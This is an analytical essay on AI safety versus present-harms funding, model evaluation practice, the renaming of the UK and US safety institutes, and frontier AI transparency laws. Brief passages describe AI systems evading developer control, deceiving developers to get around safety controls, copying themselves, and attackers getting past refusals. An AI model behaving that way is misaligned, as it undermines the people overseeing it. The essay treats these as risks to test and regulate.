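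The open call that Humanity AI (2026) announced in September covers education, labour and the economy, and the arts, but not democracy or security. MacArthur's description of the initiative puts automated decisions about credit and lending under security, so a group that wanted to challenge a biased lending model would have had to present the challenge as work on the economy.

### From $9 million to $1 billion

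Donors who worry about catastrophe usually label their grants "AI safety". The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that worldwide spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. 80,000 Hours put effective altruists' spending at about $40 million in 2019. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord guessed that total spending was between $10 million and $50 million, a range wide enough to show how poorly it was tracked.

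In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, many times any estimate of the AI safety field's annual spending. It has not given out most of that money as grants. It lists eight grants for 2025, worth $7.08 million in total, though it also runs its own programmes. Between February and August 2022, the FTX Future Fund committed roughly $32 million to AI safety. Its funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt that November, and some grantees had to return the money.

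Open Philanthropy was still spending fairly modestly when Politico investigated it. Its public database shows about $46 million for AI safety in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, gave about $33 million that year.

Funding then grew quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to AI work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity commitments, counted separately, rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

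Coefficient gives two main reasons for the rush. Its staff, like many experts, now expect AI to transform society sooner than they once did. They also expect a wave of new donors and want organisations ready to use the money well. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient first talked to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days before approving $10 million for an institute he leads.

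It also says that staff time, rather than money, is now the main limit on its work. That fits poorly with an argument that depends on an extra dollar being unusually valuable, but it doesn't weaken the case for extra workers.

Other funders have expanded too. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists the main ones in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Excluding Coefficient, its figures total about $157 million for 2025 and about $850 million expected for 2026. The largest forecasts for 2026 are $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Manifund warns that its numbers are often best guesses.

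| Year | Present harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative begins: $26 million to 2022 | About $9 million, all sources |
| 2019 | No total | About $40 million, effective altruists only |
| 2020 | No total | $10 million to $50 million, all sources |
| 2021 | $3.7 million to start Gebru's institute | $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, mostly not spent on grants |
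| 2022 | No total | About $32 million from the FTX Future Fund, February to August |
| 2023 | $200 million pledge, no period given; $30 million for Knight's institute | About $46 million from Open Philanthropy; $33 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2024 | No total | $168 million from Coefficient; $41 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2025 | Humanity AI: $500 million pledge over five years | $351 million from Coefficient; about $157 million from others |
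| 2026 | More than $18 million from Humanity AI's pooled fund | Over $1 billion expected from Coefficient; about $850 million expected from others |

Neither column shows a trend, because the entries within each cover different things. The left column mixes pledges, start-up grants and the first payments from one fund. In the right column, the 2017 entry covers all funders, the 2019 entry covers one movement's donors, and the entries from 2023 onwards cover particular funders. The $9 million for 2017 and the $1 billion for 2026 are therefore not evidence that funding grew more than a hundredfold. A single organisation's figures are a safer guide to growth. Coefficient's, which appear to use one definition, rise about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's fell from $41 million in 2024 to $35 million in 2025, then rose to $64 million in 2026,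 an overall increase of a little over half.

### What the totals hide

Even for one funder in one year, the total varies by source. Coefficient's main AI fund lists $324.3 million in grants for 2025. Adding a second fund for catastrophic risks in general, as Manifund does, brings the total to $409.3 million. Coefficient itself reports $351 million for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". The public lists also change after the fact. The second fund's 2025 total fell by $12 million within a couple of weeks in autumn 2026, apparently because Coefficient had moved grants to other dates or categories.

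Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data*, first concluded from public databases that effective altruists' giving had been falling steadily since 2022. Commenters then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. With better data, the decline disappeared. A critic or an advocate who relied on the same database that summer would have wrongly concluded that giving was falling.

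Manifund's larger database, Trace, covers $3.5 billion of grants, but Manifund (2026) cautions that an AI system assigned most of the labels that classify grants by purpose, and that some funders' totals are guesses. Trace can itemise only 9 per cent of the estimated $47 million that one fund has given.

Pledges make the funding figures for both sides less reliable. Humanity AI's $500 million is pledged through 2030, and much of the safety money in the 2026 row is also pledged. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that includes model safety and defences against biological and cyber threats. By November it had not published a list of the grants. Longview has taken down the page with its $200 million target. Coefficient counts commitments, so the 2026 total includes the Redwood grant even though Redwood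 will spend it over two years.

Some money also appears twice in Manifund's table. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants and has its own row. Manifund thinks such overlaps don't substantially change the overall picture, which is probably right since one funder accounts for more than half of the total.

Humanity AI's spending is hard to divide between present harms and catastrophic risk. It averages $100 million a year across five areas, which are democracy, labour, security, education and the humanities. No breakdown by area exists, but equal shares would give education and the humanities $40 million and the other three $60 million. It would be wrong to exclude all of that $40 million from spending on present harms, because AI already copies artists' work without permission. But an art project that helps people imagine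 better technology doesn't remedy a present harm. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) describes the security area partly in terms of risks to climate and energy systems, which could easily include catastrophic ones.

The totals for safety funding are just as mixed. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder that expects to give up to $100 million in 2026, also supports animal welfare and research on the welfare of AI systems. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include liability laws and labelling requirements, which might help a deepfake victim at least as much as they help prevent a catastrophe.

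Some company-linked money fits neither the catastrophic-risk agenda nor the present-harms one. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits, after a first round of $50 million in 2025. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says the money will help social services, arts organisations and local journalism explore what AI can do for them. Counting the 2026 round as present-harms funding would add an amount equal to half of Humanity AI's yearly average. But helping organisations use AI does not protect people from biased systems, and an AI company's foundation has an obvious interest in getting more people to use AI.

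Both columns also leave out government and company spending, which could change the comparison more than any foundation's. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI safety institute, more than Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave that year. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding for the field overtook philanthropy at about that time, and that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Judging by staff numbers and salaries, the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture probably cost about $32 million in 2023.

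Public spending on present harms was much larger than the foundations' grants, if it counts as funding for that agenda. The FTC and the EEOC each had an annual budget in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but only a small part of either went on AI. Private companies also spend money on these harms. Banks pay for fraud detection, and companies pay lawyers to help them comply with privacy law. An advocate who wanted to show that present harms were well funded would have a stronger case citing these sums than the foundations' grants, but would then have to count pandemic preparedness and cybersecurity as spending on catastrophic risk.

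### Donors in both camps

The two groups of funders overlap a little. The Packard Foundation joined both the 2023 pledge and Humanity AI. According to the foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, it has also given $450,000 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists from different countries work on reducing AI's risks. Michele Jawando of the Omidyar Network welcomed the 2023 pledge as a way to steer AI away from "both current and extreme harms".

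Money has also gone the other way. Open Philanthropy lists a fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology in its first class of technology fellows. The center, which works on civil rights, was among the first recipients of Humanity AI grants four years later. These sums are small and don't make the two agendas one, but they show that you can't reliably tell what a grant pays for from the funder's name.

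Foundations focused on present harms increased their pledges as safety funding grew, from a $26 million initiative to a $200 million pledge and then a $500 million one. Their pledges might have grown faster with less talk of extinction, but there is no sign that safety funding drew money away from present harms.

Money for AI safety is more likely to have come out of other causes that the same donors support. Jacco initially thought it was reducing Open Philanthropy's giving to global health, then withdrew some of those observations when the data improved. Coefficient says it is also increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026. Either way, it seems that money for alignment research would otherwise have gone to malaria nets or better conditions for hens, which fits Scott Alexander's guess that these donors would not have funded work on algorithmic bias instead.

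### When the claim was true

In 2017, work on catastrophic risk was receiving about $9 million a year worldwide, so "almost none" was a fair description. The other half of the claim, that present harms received more, was already doubtful. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative averaged less than half of that $9 million a year, and nobody has shown that other foundation money aimed specifically at AI's present harms made up the difference. Far more laws and agencies dealt with present harms, but work on them may not have received more grant money.

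The claim that work on catastrophic AI risk received almost no funding became hard to defend in 2019, when effective altruists alone gave about $40 million. An advocate could still truthfully say that this was tiny beside what society spends on nuclear safety or climate research, but that doesn't show how funding for catastrophic risk compared with funding for work on biased algorithms.

The comparison for 2023 depends on how quickly the ten foundations spent their $200 million. Spread over three years, it would be about $67 million a year, and over five years, $40 million. The two largest safety funders gave about $79 million in 2023. Neither agenda was clearly better funded worldwide, so an advocate who said that year that present harms had the foundation money was relying on information that was several years old.

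Since 2024 the claim has been false. Coefficient's $168 million that year exceeded the ten foundations' spending unless they paid out more than four-fifths of their pledge in twelve months. Coefficient committed three and a half times Humanity AI's yearly average in 2025, and it expects to commit ten times that average in 2026. Other present-harms grants, which nobody has counted, would narrow the gap, but they would have to total about $900 million a year to close it at the 2026 level.

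### The money in Washington

Because the charge is about Congress, grants to Washington think tanks are more relevant to it than worldwide funding totals. Open Philanthropy had been making large grants to such think tanks since 2019.

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* gives amounts for four grants, which total $112.5 million. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10 million that May. The article also mentions several grants to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, but doesn't give their amounts.

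The funders' own records show about $102 million in grants to CSET, slightly more than Politico reported. They list $55 million in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, $8 million from Open Philanthropy in January 2021, and $38.9 million in Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. CSET likewise said in 2021 that its funding had passed $100 million. The table also includes the grants to CNAS and the cost of the first fellows.

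| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55.0 million | Starting a think tank on security and emerging technology |
| CNAS | October 2020 | $0.1 million | Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8.0 million | General support |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9 million | General support, particularly for work on security and AI |
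| First technology fellows and some of their hosts | 2022 | $2.9 million | Fellowships in AI or biosecurity policy |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5.1 million | AI policy and governance |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training and research on technology policy |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10.0 million | Biosecurity |
| Total | | $125.6 million | |

The October 2023 total may be slightly too high, because Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* notes that the amount changed in April 2024. The total also combines commitments that cover several years. CSET's share was supposed to last until 2025, at about $15 million a year.

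Not all of the $125.6 million was for work on AI catastrophe. RAND's $10 million was for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, could spend the other $5.5 million as he liked, and used it for a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. CSET studies emerging technologies and national security in general, and its spokesperson told Politico that some of its researchers emphasised AI's real-world harms. CSET also had a more conventional donor, the Hewlett Foundation, which had helped to pay for the ethics initiative at MIT and Harvard. Hewlett gave $2 million for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity in 2019, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University*.

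Only the two CNAS grants, worth about $5.3 million, had AI policy or security as their whole stated purpose. Counting only those grants would be too generous to the advocates, because Open Philanthropy filed CSET's founding grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and so evidently thought the think tank would help with those risks. If even a quarter of CSET's money counts, the total is over $30 million, as much as Knight had promised for its institute at the same university.

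So "almost none" was not true of Washington in 2023, and probably hadn't been since CSET opened in 2019. At most, an advocate could have said that few people there worked specifically on loss of control, which may well have been true.

It is less certain that work on catastrophic risk had more money in Washington than work on present harms, because nobody has added up the funding for the latter. Individual grants suggest a large difference. In August 2022 the Ford Foundation approved $600,000 for a year's work at New America's Open Technology Institute, which campaigns for fair access to open and secure communications. A group like that has several such donors, and the American Civil Liberties Union has a great many, so one grant doesn't show a group's whole budget. Still, a think tank with seven years of funding from a single patron can make plans and hires that a group dependent on annual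 grants can't. These figures make Raji's complaint that her allies were outmatched easier to believe.

### Who else pays for fellows

Horizon's defenders correctly said in 2023 that other groups also pay for technologists in Congress, but the programmes differ in how many donors they have. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, whose fellowship the defenders cited, shares the cost of its congressional fellows with many scientific and engineering societies. These societies have their own interests, but no single one decides whether the programme exists.

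Horizon depended on one donor at the start. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2022 class, and its spokesperson would not tell Politico how much more it had spent since. Tax returns collected by Granted AI show that private foundations gave Horizon about $12 million in 2023 and 2024, roughly 98 per cent of it from Good Ventures. The Packard Foundation gave $75,000. These returns don't cover the undisclosed donors who gave through two charities in 2024, so Horizon's later funding may be more varied than they show.

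Foundations concerned with present harms have paid for similar training on a smaller scale. The Ford Foundation gave $500,000 over two years to the Aspen Institute's Tech Policy Hub, which prepares scientists and engineers for policy work. Ford or MacArthur could have founded an equivalent of Horizon for civil-rights technologists. A first class would have cost $2.9 million, less than 2 per cent of what they and eight other foundations pledged in November 2023.

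Open Philanthropy's funding for policy work in Washington kept growing after Politico's investigation. RAND received another $10.5 million that October, partly for a new centre on China and for its graduate school, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Good Ventures gave RAND $39.3 million over 2023 and 2024, according to tax filings in Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*. Good Ventures also records a later grant of $8.3 million to CNAS for another three years of work on AI policy, about 60 per cent more than in 2022.

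As far as outsiders can tell, funding in Washington has nevertheless grown more slowly than funding for research. None of the largest grants Coefficient described in September 2026 went to a Washington think tank. Its yearly totals don't list policy as a category, so they may or may not include the money for Congress's advisers. Coefficient recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, which suggests it intends to do more there.

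Coefficient has also tried to address the old complaint about conflicts of interest. In October 2026, according to Manifund, it said that it and Good Ventures would by default give the Against Malaria Foundation their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. That way, they have nothing to gain if a policy they fund helps one of those companies.

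## Do model evaluations serve both agendas?

Complementarity is the claim that work on one set of harms also helps with the other. If that is true, the two agendas need not compete, and it matters much less which has more money. Safety advocates often cite model evaluations as an example, because a team with the access and skill to test a model for one danger could presumably test it for others.

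*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 TIME article by Brauner and Chan, argues that present harms and the threat of extinction share root causes. Nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend, and companies have a strong incentive to release them without enough testing. Brauner and Chan, doctoral researchers who had helped collect signatures for the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, therefore want independent auditors to examine AI companies. They point out that audits had already exposed bias in facial recognition and could later catch systems that copy themselves or subvert human control. The best-known audits of facial recognition were by Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji, so safety advocates are borrowing a method that their critics made famous.

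Critics are more grudging in their support. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions. They accept that work on present accountability and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. But they think this stops once people treat existential risk as categorically more important, because present harms then always come second when resources are allocated.

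### How an evaluation works

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, says that testers first need access to the model, preferably before its release. They want both the version the company plans to sell and one without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, since a determined attacker may find a way round the refusals.

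They then choose a harm and work out how a model could contribute to it. To attack a power station, for example, someone might have to find a weakness in its computers, write code to exploit it and avoid detection. The testers look for the steps that people now lack the skill to complete, and design tests to see whether the model can supply that skill.

Automated tests are the cheapest and take a few days. Some consist of questions, while others give the model tools and a task, such as finding a piece of text hidden on a target computer. If the results are worrying, specialists spend a week or two probing the model by hand. The most serious cases may require a study with human volunteers, which can take several weeks. These studies measure uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with an AI model than with other tools, such as a search engine.

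The results mean little without a baseline. If a model gets 60 per cent of the questions right, the testers need to know how experts, beginners or older models do on the same questions. They also need to find out how well the model can perform at its best, so they reword prompts, add tools or give it extra training. They do this on separate practice tasks, because tuning the model on the real ones would inflate its score.

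A program can mark multiple-choice answers. For longer answers, the institute uses a second AI model with a marking guide written by experts, and checks its marks against human ones. Because time may be short before a release, staff write the method and a draft report before they receive the model they will test. After testing, they report their findings to the company, which still decides whether to release the model.

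### One model, two tests

Suppose a company has built a model that criminals could use for hacking and employers could use to sort job applications. To test the first use, evaluators recruit 200 people with no hacking experience and ask them to break into a harmless imitation of a company's network. Half of them have the model and half have only a search engine. If 30 of the 100 people with the model succeed and 18 of the 100 without it do, the uplift is

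30% − 18% = 12 percentage points.

With so few volunteers, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0 to 24 points, so the true uplift could be large or negligible.

For the hiring test, the evaluators write pairs of résumés that are identical except for the first name, which suggests a man on one and a woman on the other. The model scores each résumé out of 100 for the same job. The man's résumé is the baseline for the woman's, so the evaluators don't need volunteers and can run thousands of pairs in a day. If the women's résumés score 2 points lower on average, the name must be the cause, because nothing else differs.

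The two tests could share a lot, since both need access to the model, engineers who can run large experiments, and someone at the company who will act on the results. Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, could run both the résumé test and the automated hacking tasks. A legal right to audit models would also help both kinds of evaluators.

The expertise and data are different, though. A hacking test needs security specialists and a realistic network, whereas a hiring test needs realistic résumés and people who understand recruitment and discrimination law. The hacking test also measures the most a model can do with its safeguards off, while the hiring test measures what the model ordinarily does in the version that employers buy.

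Secrecy is another difference. The AI Safety Institute (2024) said it publishes only some results and keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. Developers and governments have good reason not to publish instructions for an attack, but a rejected applicant can't use a bias test that only the government and the developer have seen.

The main difference is where the harm happens. The 2-point gap affects applicants only through an employer's choice of whom to interview. Suppose the scores for each sex follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and two employers use the same model with different cut-offs.

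| Employer's cut-off | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's average score | 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| A score that only the top 5% of men reach | 5% | 3.3% | 0.65 |

Under the four-fifths rule, only the second employer has cause for concern, because its ratio is below 0.8. A test of the model can find the gap but can't show which employer has the problem. A real product may also hide applicants' names, add instructions or leave the final choice to a recruiter. Someone has to test the product itself, and an agreement with the company that built the underlying model doesn't give evaluators access to that product.

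### Britain's institute drops bias

The British government at first intended to test for both kinds of harm. In November 2023, its announcement *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised to explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) made societal impacts, including privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination, one of four priorities for evaluations. The government also planned to study these harms after a model's release, using incident reports and data on how people used the model.

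Ududec (2024) said in *Update from UK Gov's AI Safety Institute* that a single team of machine-learning researchers initially built tests for societal impacts, dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the ability to act autonomously. In February 2024 the institute published findings on bias alongside those on misuse. It reported that newer image models still produced stereotypes that outside researchers had found in older ones.

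The institute had also designed a test much like the one with paired résumés, in which a chatbot gave career advice to invented teenagers whose sex and parents' jobs varied. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13 per cent of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead. The institute published figures for only this comparison, so the gap may not be typical. Still, an organisation created largely because of fears about extreme risks had found class bias in a chatbot, which is an example of complementarity.

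By October 2024, the institute's description of its work on societal impacts mentioned manipulation and unsafe advice but not discrimination. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after Vice President JD Vance urged governments at a summit in Paris not to be too risk-averse about AI. Fortune (2025) reported that the government stressed the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

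In his statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle presented the new name as a better description of what the team had always done. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also insisted that it had focused on security from the start. This is hard to reconcile with the founding document, or with Hogarth's *Third progress report* (2024), in which he announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, was joining to lead the work on societal impacts.

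Kyle said his department was dealing with bias in other ways, including a Fairness Innovation Challenge that supports people developing solutions. That may be useful, but he didn't say that anyone else in government would test frontier models for bias before release. The institute had the access to run such tests, and its programme was the obvious place for them.

Several present harms stayed within the AI Security Institute's remit. Kyle named fraud and child sexual abuse, and set up a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the change, also includes AI's effects on jobs and the effects of chatbots' advice about health, relationships and careers. The career-advice test would fit this agenda quite well, but the agenda covers whether advice helps or harms users, not whether it treats some groups worse than others.

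In 2026 the AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It lists cyberattacks, safeguards, alignment, control of AI systems, autonomy, influence on people and society's resilience as examples of its research areas. Its recent work includes tests of hacking ability and a study of how to make chatbots flatter users less. It says it set up its resilience team partly because chatbots had influenced young people towards self-harm. Its work therefore still serves part of the present-harms agenda, but the list does not include discrimination, which critics raise most often.

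In Britain, evaluators have no right to audit models for either agenda. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute can't compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out, but say this voluntary arrangement is under threat. If companies became less willing to cooperate, tests for bias and for dangerous capabilities would both suffer.

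### The American institute changes too

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes agreements that gave the institute access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, like the British arrangements.

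The Trump administration began changing the institute's priorities before it changed the name. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) describes new guidance, uncovered by Wired, for scientists working with the institute. NIST had removed both camps' usual terms ("AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness") from the skills it expected of these scientists, and told them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

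In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed it to test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The statement also directed CAISI to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, compare American and foreign models, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation. It mentions neither discrimination nor loss of control, though "such as" leaves room for other risks.

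The following month, Trump told NIST in his AI plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks. The administration also directed federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who ensure their systems are free from "top-down ideological bias", as the think tank Brookings noted. Testers could check for political slant much as they check for bias in résumé screening, by asking a model the same question about politicians of each party, but the administration wants to know only about political slant.

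CAISI's remit still centres on national security in 2026. A June draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would have the commerce secretary establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST. The name includes neither "safety" nor "fairness".

### Did safety advocates want this?

Safety advocates did not oppose testing for social harms when it began. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* listed societal impacts among the British institute's four areas of work and did not suggest that they were a distraction.

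AI safety advocates mostly accepted the end of bias work. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned for laws against catastrophic AI risk, criticised the British change because it seemed to leave out accidents. The group compared focusing on misuse alone to worrying about who is flying a plane while ignoring whether the plane is safe. But on discrimination, it conceded in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that "the merit of preventing bias can be debated". It also said it would be fine for the United States to copy the new name, as long as the American institute kept working on both misuse and technical failures.

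Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, was more positive about CAISI. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The announcement doesn't mention bias. Berger and Oehlsen don't mention it either in their list of valuable evaluations, which includes tests for deceptive behaviour, sabotage, hacking and biological research.

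The objections to losing bias work came from the camp focused on present harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, expressed alarm in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute* criticised the turn towards defence and warned that military use of frontier models carries its own security risks.

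None of this shows that safety advocates asked either government to stop testing for bias. But they gave up bias testing more easily than people who strongly believed the two agendas complement each other should have. If bias tests also help people understand catastrophic risk, advocates had their own reason to defend them. The Center for AI Policy defended work on technical failures in general but treated bias as a separate, more political subject.

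Müller and Spielkamp could fairly say that the two agendas stopped complementing each other, as they expected, and that work on present harms lost out. Their explanation fits less well, because they blame calculations that give enormous weight to future generations, whereas Kyle justified the change on grounds of national security and crime, and Lutnick complained about censorship and regulation. Those reasons would have counted against bias work even if nobody in government had worried about extinction.

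### Harms that depend on the setting

Many critics would be dissatisfied even if both institutes restored their bias tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) distinguishes a narrow view of evaluation, which covers tests of the model and its outputs, from a broader view that also covers a deployed system's effects on users and society. On the broader view, even thorough testing before release is only a start.

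One of Brauner and Chan's own examples shows why. A health-care system meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most used past spending as a stand-in for need. Less money had been available for Black patients because of institutional racism, so the system underestimated how much care they needed. It could still have scored well on a test of how accurately it predicted spending. To find the harm, someone had to ask what the hospital was using the prediction for and whose needs the spending figures missed.

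In their other main example, the Dutch tax authority used AI-generated risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. A good test might have revealed the false accusations in advance, but not that officials would demand repayments so large that families fell into poverty.

Researchers who study AI in its social setting often examine three things: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and how its widespread use affects institutions and society. The critics are right that testing the model alone covers only the first, but this is a problem for tests of catastrophic risk too. A model that can write malicious code is much less dangerous if the likely attackers can't use the code or the targets have good defences. The UK institute acknowledges that factors outside an AI system affect the risk. Its uplift studies examine what people do with a model, so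 they go beyond testing the model alone, although under controlled conditions.

Some researchers reply that the division between the two agendas is misleading. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety. They selected these from 2,783 papers, which they found by searching two large databases and adding papers cited in or citing 11 influential works. They grouped the risks in the selected papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning failures caused by faulty or unusual data. The others were lack of monitoring, misspecified systems, lack of control, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks, changing conditions and undesirable behaviour.

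Only a few of the papers directly discussed existential risk. Many more dealt with practical problems in current systems, and methods for testing AI were the third most common kind of contribution. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older safety engineering, as in aviation and medicine, and that strictly dividing near-term from long-term problems oversimplifies it. They worry that making existential risk the defining concern drives away researchers who could help, though they don't dismiss the risk itself.

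The paired résumés support the argument that model evaluations serve both agendas. A robustness test checks whether a small change that should make no difference, such as a different name on a résumé, alters a system's answer. The health-care system optimized for a measurable stand-in for what its designers wanted, and many people who worry about loss of control fear that more capable systems will do the same.

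However, the review is weaker evidence about discrimination than its title might suggest. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for AI papers using terms beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", but did not include "fair", "bias" or "discrimination" as search terms. They also excluded papers whose findings applied only to one very specific use of AI, which could rule out a study of a single hiring product. A paper on noisy data may help both camps without addressing either's main concern.

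The sample probably underrepresents catastrophic risk as well. It includes only a few influential preprints and leaves out online forums, where much of that research appears, and the search ended in November 2023. The review shows that a large body of practical safety research belongs to neither camp. Researchers would need to include fairness papers and preprints, and compare the tests used in them, to find out how far the camps' methods overlap.

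## Do transparency laws serve both agendas?

The British and American institutes can test new models only if companies let them. Transparency laws depend less on goodwill, because they require developers to publish what they have done about certain dangers and to tell the government when something goes wrong. Safety advocates say these laws help everyone, since a civil-rights lawyer can read a company's report as easily as a biosecurity expert can. Both can read it, but the report is useful to the lawyer only if it covers something the lawyer cares about.

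### What developers have to disclose

Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million.

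A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model has catastrophic capabilities, what it does if so, how it uses outside assessors and how it stops people from stealing unreleased models. With each new model, the company publishes a transparency report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Usually every three months, it also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any risks it has found in its own staff's use of its models.

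SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than people usually do. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
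- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and death or injury caused by losing control of a model or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The only kind that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. The deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

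New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions almost word for word. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report most incidents and requires their frameworks to describe their methods "in detail". The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

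The European Union's AI Act sets two levels of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

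The EU's definitions are much broader than the American ones. Systemic risk covers large-scale negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A serious incident can be a single death, serious damage to someone's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

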